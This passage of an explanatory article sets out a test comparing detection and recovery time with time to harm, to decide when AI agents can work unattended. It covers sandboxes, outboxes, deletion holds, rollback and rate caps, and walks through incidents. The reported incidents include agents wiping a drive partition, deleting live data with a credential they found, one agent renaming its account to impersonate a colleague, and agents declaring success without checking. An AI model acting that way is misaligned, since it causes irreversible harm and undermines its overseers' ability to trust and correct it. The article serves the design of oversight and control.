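Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built *Cordon*, a system that does this automatically. In one test case, a cleanup command stays inside the folder the agent is allowed to change, so a check on the folder alone would let it through. Cordon runs the command on the copy, finds that it would delete more files than a preset limit allows, and discards all the deletions.

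A copy protects only against changes that the software can observe. If the agent uses a plugin that writes outside the copy, Cordon either blocks the action or records that it crossed the boundary. People may also edit the original while the agent works, so a long task can end in a difficult merge. Once a reviewer approves a bad change, the copy no longer protects against it.

### Holding outgoing messages

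An email can't be tested on a copy, because the recipient is outside the copy. Cordon therefore holds outgoing messages in an *outbox*. Each entry stores the message's destination, its content, the earlier results the content came from, and whether the agent has permission to send the message. Cordon releases the message if the whole task passes its checks and cancels it if the task fails. If a person has to release the message, the outbox is an approval gate.

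Waiting until the end also allows a check on the whole task. In one example from Chen and colleagues, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret access key, summarises them and prepares a message for the team's chat. Every step looks reasonable, yet the key could reach the chat through the summary. A filter that searches for the exact key might miss a reworded or encoded version, so Cordon tracks which results each message depends on.

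Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks, each with a risky step. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Imitations of existing defences stopped 14, detected 5 only after the damage, and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45, but it would probably do worse on other tasks, since its designers built these around the kinds of failure it checks for. Cordon didn't noticeably reduce success on two sets of ordinary tasks. On the risky tasks, when an approver allowed every request, the average time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds.

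An outbox delays the agent's work when the agent needs a reply. If the agent has to ask a supplier which of two orders an invoice belongs to, it can't finish while the outbox is holding the question. The outbox also can't recall a sent message.

### Delaying deletions

Deletions are easier to delay, since usually nobody is waiting for them. The storage system moves a deleted file to a holding area, records where it came from and when, and erases it at the end of the hold unless somebody restores it first. The company pays for the extra storage. A hold doesn't work for data the company must erase at once, and it doesn't protect a file the agent overwrites instead of deleting.

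A hold on deletions has to apply to every way of deleting a file. Google's Antigravity agent, for instance, wiped a drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. A hold that the storage system enforces, and that the agent has no permission to change, would have covered that command too.

Suppose the hold lasts 24 hours. Someone reviews the list of held files every 8 hours, day and night, and needs one hour to restore a file. If the reviewer never misses a wrong deletion, D + R is at most 9 hours, which leaves at least 15 hours to spare.

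A more realistic reviewer recognises 60% of wrong deletions at each reading and rereads the whole list every time. If the first review comes $w$ hours after a deletion, the third comes after $w + 16$ hours. Restoration takes an hour, so the third review helps only if $w$ is at most 7, which is true for seven deletions in eight. The share of wrong deletions that become permanent is then

$$\tfrac{7}{8}\times 0.4^3 + \tfrac{1}{8}\times 0.4^2 \approx 7.6\%.$$

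A 25-hour hold would guarantee three useful reviews and lower this to 6.4%. In general, a hold must last at least $kT + R$ to guarantee $k$ reviews, where $T$ is the time between reviews.

Now keep the 24-hour hold but remove the reviews. A wrong deletion comes to light only if somebody happens to look for the file. If that takes 30 days on average and is equally likely at any time, the chance that it happens within the first 23 hours is

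$$1 - e^{-23/720} \approx 3\%.$$

| Arrangement | Wrong deletions that become permanent |
|---|---|
| No hold | 100% |
| 24-hour hold, no review | 97% |
| 24-hour hold, review every 8 hours | 7.6% |
| 25-hour hold, review every 8 hours | 6.4% |

Without reviews, the hold would have to last about three weeks to save even half of the files. If reviews stop from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday, the hold has to last at least 65 hours, or its countdown has to pause over the weekend.

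### Snapshots

Snapshots don't delay the agent's work. Software records the state of the files at intervals, and a person or the agent can later restore one of these states. The damage stays reversible as long as the company keeps a snapshot from before the mistake. If it keeps snapshots for 30 days and finds the mistake 40 days after it happened, every remaining snapshot contains the mistake.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets the agent itself decide when to return to an earlier checkpoint. The system saves a checkpoint at each decision, storing the files and the *context*, the record of instructions and results that the model works from. When the agent is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the files and context, adds the note, and lets the agent try again.

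On 82 engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 62.2% of the time when it could only continue from its current state, and 87.8% of the time with AgentRewind. Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 failed runs and let both methods resume from the same point. AgentRewind rescued 30% of them, while continuing from the current state rescued 8%. But they had adapted the 82 tasks themselves, and the gain was much smaller on an established benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the success rate rose from 78.7% to 83.1%.

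Restoring only part of the state can be worse than restoring nothing. When AgentRewind reset the context but not the files, the success rate fell to 43.9%, probably because the agent's record of its work no longer matched the files.

Going back too far also loses useful work. In one task, an agent repaired a library for reading astronomical images, then ran a command with the wrong setting and overwrote six test files it was supposed to preserve. Restarting from the beginning recovered those files but discarded the repairs, and all 26 such attempts failed. AgentRewind returned to the point just before the bad command, kept the repairs and completed the task.

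Restoring a shared system to an earlier state may discard other people's work. If the company restored its ledger to the 10 p.m. version to remove the mismatched invoice, it would also lose every correct entry the agent made that night and anything colleagues posted before 9 a.m. The accountant avoids this by reversing only the wrong entry.

Common tools may also restore less than people expect. Chen and colleagues ran 15 trials of scripted failures and tried to undo each with Git, which GoEx also uses for files. An ordinary Git restore left a median of 73 differences, and the agent couldn't properly resume work in any trial. A more thorough Git cleanup succeeded in 12 trials and failed when the agent had changed file permissions, while Cordon succeeded in all 15.

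### Compensating actions

Restoring a snapshot can't reverse a payment or unsend a message, and Zhuang and colleagues say that AgentRewind can't undo network requests or effects on outside services. The company then needs a compensating action, such as a refund, a cancellation or a correction. The system has to store details such as the payment reference so that this action applies to the right payment or message. Patil and colleagues point out that "delete message" doesn't sufficiently reverse "send message", because it doesn't specify how many messages to delete.

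GoEx stores each action with a reversal, which the user can trigger after seeing the result. Developers can supply these pairs, or a language model can propose a reversal, and GoEx then records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues accept that the model may be wrong once for each new kind of action. That seems fine for a chat message, but one failed reversal of a large payment could be very expensive. For files and databases, GoEx can first try the reversal on a small test copy, but a company can't test a refund from a real supplier this way.

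For databases, GoEx also offers a stronger option, which leaves the whole change uncommitted until the user confirms it or rolls it back. This guarantees that the change can be undone, but other users may have to wait for the decision. A generated reversal avoids that wait but may not work.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that an agent returned to an earlier state may repeat payments it has already made. Ordinary software prevents this by attaching a key to each request and refusing a second request with the same key. But an agent's model writes the request afresh, so a key that depends on the wording may change. For the invoice agent, the supplier's name and invoice number would make a safer key, since they stay the same however the agent words the request.

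Compensation also depends on people outside the company, and a thief won't send a refund.

### Caps on amount and rate

A cap keeps a running total of what the agent has spent, deleted or sent, and stops the agent at a preset limit until a person intervenes. It reverses nothing, but it slows damage that accumulates. If the company can accept a loss of $X$ and the agent can lose at most $r$ per hour, reaching that loss takes at least $X/r$ hours. With this as H, the test becomes

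$$r < \frac{X}{D+R}.$$

A company that can accept a £5,000 loss and needs 10 hours to find and stop a mistake should set the cap below £500 an hour. Under that cap, the £18,400 payment to the thief would have had to wait for a person.

A limit on an agent's actions has to cover damage as well as commands. Antigravity erased a drive partition with one command, so a limit of ten commands a minute would not have stopped it. A limit on deleted files would have worked if the software had counted the files before deleting any. In the mass deletion that a developer reported on Reddit, a limit of 100 files would have stopped Claude Code in about a fifth of a second, assuming it deleted files at a steady rate.

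GoEx confines damage mainly by withholding credentials. If the user asks for a Slack message, the agent gets access to Slack but not to the user's bank. The check only searches the user's request for the name of a service, so a request to send a Slack message about the bank would presumably give the agent access to both. Withholding a credential also doesn't help if the agent can find another one, as happened at PocketOS.

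### When the backup fails too

Restoring anything requires a stored copy that survives the loss of the original. PocketOS lost its backups because it kept them in the volume that was deleted. A copy is much safer if the agent's credentials don't give access to it and someone regularly tests it by restoring a file.

In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed the new season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* after the finished edit was deleted. The backup system had also failed, leaving only the raw footage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. Editors had to recut every episode, and the premiere moved from 22 November to 2027 (Prada, 2026, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*). Örn (2026) reports in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* that the deletion destroyed many hundreds of days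 of work.

The cause is disputed. Unnamed sources told the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to the server and that the agent deleted the season. TV4 investigated and blamed human error. On 19 October it was still denying that an AI agent was responsible, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). The case is therefore weak evidence about agents, but the same safeguards would have helped whether an agent or a person deleted the season. A hold on deletions applies to people as well as programs, and a trial restoration might have exposed the failed backup while the edit still existed.

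The editors could redo the deleted work from the raw footage, but that took too long to save the November premiere, so the deletion wasn't reversible in any useful sense. When a company decides whether it can undo an action, it should compare the recovery time with the next deadline. Recovery time is part of R, and here R was much longer than the five weeks left before the broadcast.

### Recovery in research

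Researchers have paid little attention to undoing agents' mistakes. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. Only 27 (6%) offered any form of rollback, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. The 27 include systems that only restore an agent's memory and systems that unwind a half-finished task. Ding and colleagues say that undoing an effect on the outside world is rarer still. The survey doesn't cover agents that start fresh each time, so the share could be different for agent research in general.

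Even a good undo needs someone to notice the mistake. In AgentRewind's main tests, a checking program told the agent which requirement it had failed, so the results are weak evidence about mistakes that nobody points out. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs and found that 72% contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. An AI model made these judgements, and most of the runs were attempts to answer questions, so the proportions may not hold for agents that pay bills.

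A note about the failed attempt helps to prevent such repetition. Without its notes, AgentRewind's success rate fell from 87.8% to 51.2%.

Once someone has found the harm, there may be several ways to repair it. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,130 comparisons in which people judged pairs of repair plans for invented accidents, with ratings of eight qualities, including speed, thoroughness, side effects and how well the plan prevents a repeat. People generally preferred fast, narrowly targeted repairs to thorough ones. In situations involving mental health support, they gave more weight to clear communication and to consulting the user.

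They often disagreed, however. When two people independently judged 130 of the pairs, their agreement was only slightly better than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.15). Li and colleagues attribute this to real differences in values, though unclear scenarios or careless ratings could also have contributed. Given this disagreement, a company should probably decide before an accident who will choose the repair. The raters also weren't living with the consequences, whereas an accountant who has just found one forged invoice might reasonably want a slow check of every bank account the agent changed that month.

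Li and colleagues then built BackBench, a set of 50 tasks in which an agent must repair harm done on a computer. They had an agent draft ten repair plans for each task and used a small model, trained on people's comparisons, to choose one. They estimate that people would prefer the result to an ordinary agent's repair 67% of the time. This figure doesn't measure how often either repair fully undid the harm.

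One BackBench task begins after an agent has posted a file of sensitive employee information in a company's public chat channel. In the repair that Li and colleagues describe, the agent deletes the message, confirms that only the accounting team can open the file, posts it in the right channel and tells the people involved about the error. The agent probably can't do much more, but some colleagues may already have read the file.

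## Which tasks can be left unattended

Some tasks pass the test D + R < H with weeks to spare, and others fail it even when a supervisor watches constantly. The table applies the test to six common tasks. The times are guesses for illustration, except the six weeks for a client report, which come from a real case. Dispatching happens during the day and the other work runs overnight, with the live supervisor watching throughout.

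| Task | Likeliest serious mistake | H | Sign it leaves | D + R, live | D + R, later review | Verdict | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small payments and record updates | Pays an invoice twice | 3 weeks, until a refund becomes difficult | The supplier's total is too high | 1 min + 5 min | 9 h + 1 day | Unattended, with review each morning | The agent can change bank details |
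| Code on a separate branch | Breaks a requirement that no test covers | 2 days, until release | A line in the list of changes | 10 min + 1 min | 10 h + 10 min | Unattended until the merge | The agent can merge its own code |
| Research report for a client | Invents a source | 6 weeks, until publication | Nobody can find the source | Rarely noticed | 2 days + 1 h, if someone looks up the sources | Unattended until delivery | Nobody looks up the sources |
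| Dispatching workers or equipment | Sends the last free crew on a needless visit | 20 min, until an urgent job goes without a crew | No crew left on the map | 5 min + 2 min | 1 day + 1 h | Live supervision | Visits take place the next day |
| Email to customers | Sends private details to the wrong person | Near zero | Often none until a complaint | 12 s + 9 s | 9 h + 1 h | Approval gate | The agent can only fill in fixed templates |
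| Change to a production database | Deletes too many records | Seconds | The record count falls | 12 s + 9 s | 9 h + 2 h | Approval gate, or no access | The agent works on a copy |

The verdicts form four groups: later review is enough, the agent can work alone until one gated step, someone has to follow the work live, or harm would happen too fast for anyone watching to stop it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, similarly recommends automatic checking where reliable tests exist, records and review where feedback is weak or slow, and strict controls where actions are irreversible. But these rules don't compare time to detect with time to harm, so they aren't enough to decide whether someone must watch an overnight run.

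### Payments and records: review the next morning

An agent can run unattended if its mistakes can still be corrected well after someone finds them. Small payments to known suppliers usually qualify, because an honest supplier will normally refund a duplicate. Live supervision would find the duplicate about nine hours sooner, which makes almost no difference when H is three weeks.

This verdict doesn't require a very accurate agent. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 fully completed only about one task in ten, although it met about 56% of the individual requirements. Routine payments should be easier, and newer models may do better. But errors take time to correct. If an agent got 40 of its 200 entries wrong each night and each correction took 15 minutes, the accountant would spend ten hours a day on corrections, and the company might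 as well make the entries by hand.

The reviewer also needs a check that suits the likely mistakes. Laban and colleagues found that about 80% of the damage to documents came from a few rounds of editing that each lost at least 10 points out of 100, so a spot check would find nothing on most nights. The strongest models mostly garbled content instead of deleting it, so counting the records might not reveal the damage. Comparing each supplier's total before and after the run would catch many more of the changed amounts.

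Some record updates do harm much sooner than others. A wrong delivery address does nothing until the next order, but a wrong entry in a patient's allergy record could injure someone within the hour, so updates to allergy records need a gate. Changes to bank details need one too, even when no fraud is involved, because, as Fortune points out, the recipient of a mistaken transfer may refuse to return it.

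Unattended jobs should also fail visibly. *Agentao* (2026) describes software that can run an agent every night to write a digest of project news, with nobody present to answer the agent's questions. The operator decides in advance what the agent may do, and the agent must end with a result line in a fixed format. If the line is missing, or the agent attempts a forbidden action or runs out of steps, the software reports a failure and can alert a person.

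The result line proves only that the agent finished. According to *Goal-Autopilot* (2026), the main failure of unattended agents is declaring success without checking. The morning reviewer should therefore inspect the work itself rather than rely on the agent's message that it is done.

An agent can even choose its own work if it can't do anything lasting. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an overnight session that began once the user had been away for 30 minutes. The agent picked its own tasks under a policy that allowed inspection, reports, new tools and reversible maintenance on the computer, but no publishing, payments or destructive changes. A company should enforce such a policy through the agent's permissions.

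### Code and reports: stop before one step

Some work is harmless for days and then becomes hard to reverse at a single step. A *branch* is a parallel version of a program that customers don't use, so a mistake there matters only after someone merges the branch into the main version. A report does little harm until the client receives it. The agent can work alone up to that step, where the result waits at an approval gate.

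Review without a gate might also happen in time, since the release is two days away, but the release would go ahead even if no one had reviewed the work.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes scientific computing software whose agent can read files, and edit those in the user's own workflow and data directories, without approval. It needs approval to write anywhere else or to submit a job for processing. The developers would let it take more actions on its own only after evidence that it can do so reliably without human correction.

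Code is particularly suitable for unattended work. Of the 52 fields that Laban and colleagues tested, Python programming was the only one in which most models (17 of 19) lost almost nothing. Programmers also have automatic tests. However, the changes that Sun and colleagues planted passed every existing test, so someone still has to compare the code with the requirements.

If a branch turns out badly, deleting the whole branch is usually safer than undoing individual steps. When Waghmare and Sufi tried the documented way of undoing a commit (a saved set of changes) in the middle of a merge, it didn't fully restore the state of the merge.

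A branch is also less isolated than it looks if saving code to it starts tests that send real emails or use live passwords. The agent at PocketOS was working in a test environment when it deleted the live data.

An approval can go out of date before the agent acts on it. For example, a manager might approve a payment on Thursday, and the supplier might cancel the invoice on Friday. Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, propose rechecking the facts behind an approval at the moment of action. In a scripted replay of 42 cases, their system identified 15 approvals that later changes had invalidated. It held back 14 of the actions and compensated for one that had already taken effect. They compared it with a system designed never to recheck, so the result doesn't show how often approvals go out of date in practice.

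### Deloitte's invented references

Deloitte had plenty of time to review its A$440,000 report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, but the published version still contained invented references. In a letter released by the Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte explains that its staff gave AI tools a source list and draft citations, and asked the tools to complete the citations in a set style. The staff reviewed the output but caught only some of the errors. Because they used AI for a clerical step and did not leave an agent to write the report, the case is mainly evidence about review.

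The client, DEWR, checked the references too. On 1 July 2025, it sent Deloitte a list of twelve formatting problems, nine about broken links and three about page numbers (DEWR, 2025). Testing links can't reveal an invented book that has no link.

Deloitte dated the final report 4 July, and the department released it on 14 August, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025). On 22 August, a journalist sent the department a list of errors from a welfare academic, whom Newsday (2025) names as Chris Rudge of Sydney University. According to the list, which is in the correspondence DEWR (2025) published, one nonexistent book appears on five pages of the report. On 27 August, the journalist pointed out that the report quotes paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs.

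If publication was the first lasting damage, H was at least 41 days and D was at least 49. Anyone who looked up the sources during those 41 days could have prevented the harm. Watching the AI tool would probably not have helped, because an invented title looks like a real one on the screen.

The missing check would have taken only about 12 hours, assuming five minutes to look up each of the report's 138 or more footnotes. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000. The department later did a check of this kind, marking each citation as accurate or in need of review, with notes such as "Unable to find". In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that its staff had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes.

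Before delivery, R would have been the few minutes needed to delete or replace a reference. After publication, R was six weeks, from the journalist's first message to the department's release of a corrected version on 3 October. That version needed further corrections in February 2026, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

Other reports went unchecked for much longer. The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released a health care report in May 2025, and a local news outlet found false citations in it that November (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *GPTZero Flags Fabricated Citations in PwC Middle East Reports* describes apparent AI errors in four reports, the earliest from 2024. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, also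 examined an October 2025 KPMG report and found that only 5 of its 45 citations pointed accurately to real sources, according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*.

Outsiders found the errors in all of these cases, and nobody knows how many similar reports have escaped notice. A company shouldn't treat a task as safe just because its harm is slow to arrive, since six extra months before publication won't prevent the harm if nobody looks up the sources.

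A source check also finds only bad sources. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* that critics found invented references in a Deloitte study of university mergers for Western Australia in October 2026. Journalists later found that two costs in its appendix added up to A$659 million, but the study gave the total as A$399 million. It isn't clear whether AI caused that error, but a spreadsheet would have caught it. A company that delegates a report therefore needs separate checks for the sources, the sums and the argument. It could also have software reject citations to any document its staff haven't saved to a library, which would stop invented titles without anyone looking them up.

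### Dispatching: follow the work as it happens

Live supervision is most useful when each step looks reasonable but the steps together cause harm. An agent at a water company with three repair crews might send one to a dripping tap, another to a complaint about low pressure, and the third across town to inspect a meter. If a main then bursts, no crew is free. An approver who saw one visit at a time would probably have allowed all three, and a review the next morning would be too late. A dispatcher watching a map could see that the company was running out of free crews and call one back within minutes.

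Repairing a live online service can go wrong in a similar way. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then worsen the situation with further actions based on it.

If the company books visits a day ahead, H is nearly a day for most mistakes, and a dispatcher can correct the whole schedule that afternoon. H may be seconds if the agent controls a crane or a drill that moves immediately, so the machine needs an automatic limit or a gate instead of a watcher.

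Watching the work does little good if nobody is in a position to stop it. In early 2018, an Australian telecommunications company gave a bot control over every fault report on its network. AI Incident Database's *A Lesson Worth $11 Million* (2020) reproduces a first-hand account of the project. For each report, the bot could fix the fault remotely, send a technician or pass the case to a person. Within a few weeks, the company noticed that the bot was sending far too many technicians.

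The automation team couldn't turn the bot off because every report went through it. To save money, the company had already let go the people who would have had to handle the reports instead. So the bot kept sending technicians during a separate repair project, which took more than a year. The company lost about $11 million in all, or roughly $30,000 a day if spread evenly over one year.

D was a few weeks and R was more than a year. The account is somewhat inconsistent, since it also claims that detecting the failure took longer than fixing it. It doesn't name the company, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 194* lists no other report of the case, so the figures are uncertain. Still, the reason for the long R is plausible, and any company that replaces its staff with an agent could face the same problem.

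A daily count of technician visits would probably have revealed the problem sooner than checking visits individually. Suppose the network has 1,000 faults a day and 10% normally need a technician. With only chance variation, there would be between about 80 and 120 visits on most days. If the bot starts sending technicians to 15% of faults, the count rises to about 150, which stands out on the first day even if every visit looks sensible.

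A company can keep R short by giving an agent only as much work as people could take back. If the remaining staff can handle 100 extra faults a day, the bot should start with at most 100 of the 1,000. The company can then stop the bot as soon as it suspects a problem, without hiring anyone first.

### Email and databases: too fast to watch

When an agent's mistake does harm within seconds, neither live supervision nor later review can prevent it. If an agent emails one customer's medical details to another, even an attentive supervisor needs about 21 seconds to stop it. A wrong promise does harm more slowly. If the agent offers 60 days for returns instead of 30, the company can usually send a correction or honour the offer at modest cost. But an agent that can write any text to any address can make both mistakes, so the company has to plan for the one that does harm faster.

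If an agent sends 300 emails a night, approving each one at a minute apiece would take five hours, and the approver would soon start approving them without reading them. Narrowing the agent's permissions helps more. Suppose 270 of the emails are delivery notices, for which the agent only picks a fixed template and the software fills in the customer's own order and address. These can go out unattended, because an apology is enough if the agent picks the wrong template. The other 30 contain free text and can wait until morning, when approving them would take half an hour.

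Someone approving a command on a production database, which holds the records a business is using, should see the command's effect and not just its text. "This will delete 48,200 of 50,000 customer records" is much harder to approve by accident than a line of code. A cap on deletions also helps, and an agent that never needs to delete anything shouldn't have permission to.

As with files, undoing a change to a database can erase later work, and the loss can be hard to spot. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with SQLite, a small database program. An agent created a table, and someone else then added a row to it. Removing the table undid the agent's change but also erased the new row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so anyone who compared it with the old copy would have concluded that the undo had worked.

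If the agent prepares and tests its change on a copy of the database, it can work alone all night. A person then runs the finished change on the real database, so the task belongs in the same group as code on a branch.

### Dividing a long task

A long task often contains only a few steps with a short H. Suppose an agent for an online shop spends two hours studying sales and 1 hour 50 minutes preparing a list of discounts. It then takes one minute to change the prices and nine minutes to email 5,000 customers. Treated as a single four-hour task, the job has an H near zero because of the emails. If the company splits the job before the price change and again before the emails, the agent can do the first 3 hours 50 minutes unattended. A manager then spends perhaps ten minutes checking the list and five minutes checking the email.

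*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a run that shows how few steps may need an approval gate. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Instead, it renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the next 81 turns waiting for a reply. It took 98 actions over 22 minutes, but only the renaming and the message changed anything outside the agent. Gating those two actions would have required only two approvals, and the request to rename an account would have looked odd to almost anyone.

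The company has to divide the agent's permissions as well as its schedule. If the agent can already send email while it studies the sales, H is near zero from the first minute. The agent should have read-only access during the analysis, and the software should let it change prices or send messages only after the relevant approval.

An early check can also save work, even when H is long. In the failed runs from the same study, the fault typically entered 18% of the way through, and the median gap before a visible symptom was 67% of the run. In a ten-hour run, the mistake would occur after 1 hour 48 minutes and become visible 6 hours 42 minutes later. The proportions may differ for other work, but a five-minute check of the agent's plan and source data after the first hour or two could save most of a night's work.

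Smaller pieces may also contain fewer errors. Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 edit documents of different lengths 20 times. Documents of about 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, scored 91 out of 100 at the end, and those of about 10,000 tokens scored 60. But splitting and merging documents were among the operations that models handled worst, so ordinary software should do the dividing where possible.

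### A procedure for a new task

A team can apply the test to a new task in an hour or two, plus the time for a drill:

1. **List the actions.** Include everything the agent could do with any password or tool it can reach, and remove the permissions it doesn't need.
2. **Estimate H for each action.** Use the shortest time to an effect that nobody could undo, and try out any undo or backup that the estimate relies on.
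3. **Name the sign.** For each serious mistake, write down what a reviewer would see and where. If there is nothing to see, add a check that would reveal the mistake, or don't delegate that part.
4. **Time D and R.** Plant a harmless mistake and measure how long people take to find it and stop the agent. Do this at a bad time, such as a Friday evening.
5. **Choose the cheapest arrangement that passes.** Start with later review. If one step fails, put a gate before it. If the trouble builds up over many steps, use live supervision, provided that H leaves enough time to respond.
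6. **Decide what happens after a stop.** Name the person who can stop the agent without asking anyone, and the people who will do its work in the meantime.

The team also needs records that let it trace a mistake. In *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong*, Kaffes advises recording what changed, when, which agent changed it, and who relied on the change next. The last item is easy to forget, but the team needs it because R includes contacting everyone who used a wrong figure.

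Sometimes changing the schedule is enough. A bakery chain might have an agent that orders flour at 10 p.m. from a supplier that accepts cancellations until 6 a.m. H is 8 hours, but the manager reads the orders at 9 a.m., so D is 11 hours and the review is too late. If the agent places its orders at 2 p.m. and the manager reads them at 4:30, D is 2 hours 30 minutes and H is 16 hours. The task now passes with the same agent and the same amount of review.

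The team should repeat the procedure whenever someone changes the model, the tools, the permissions or the task. It should do the same when people's working hours change, since a daily review in November may become a ten-day gap over Christmas, and when volume rises sharply, because damage accumulates faster and each reviewer has more to read. After a serious mistake, including one that somebody caught in time, the team should compare the real H, D and R with its estimates. It should also repeat the procedure every few months even if nothing seems to have changed, since the flour supplier might have moved its cancellation deadline to midnight without anyone at the bakery noticing.
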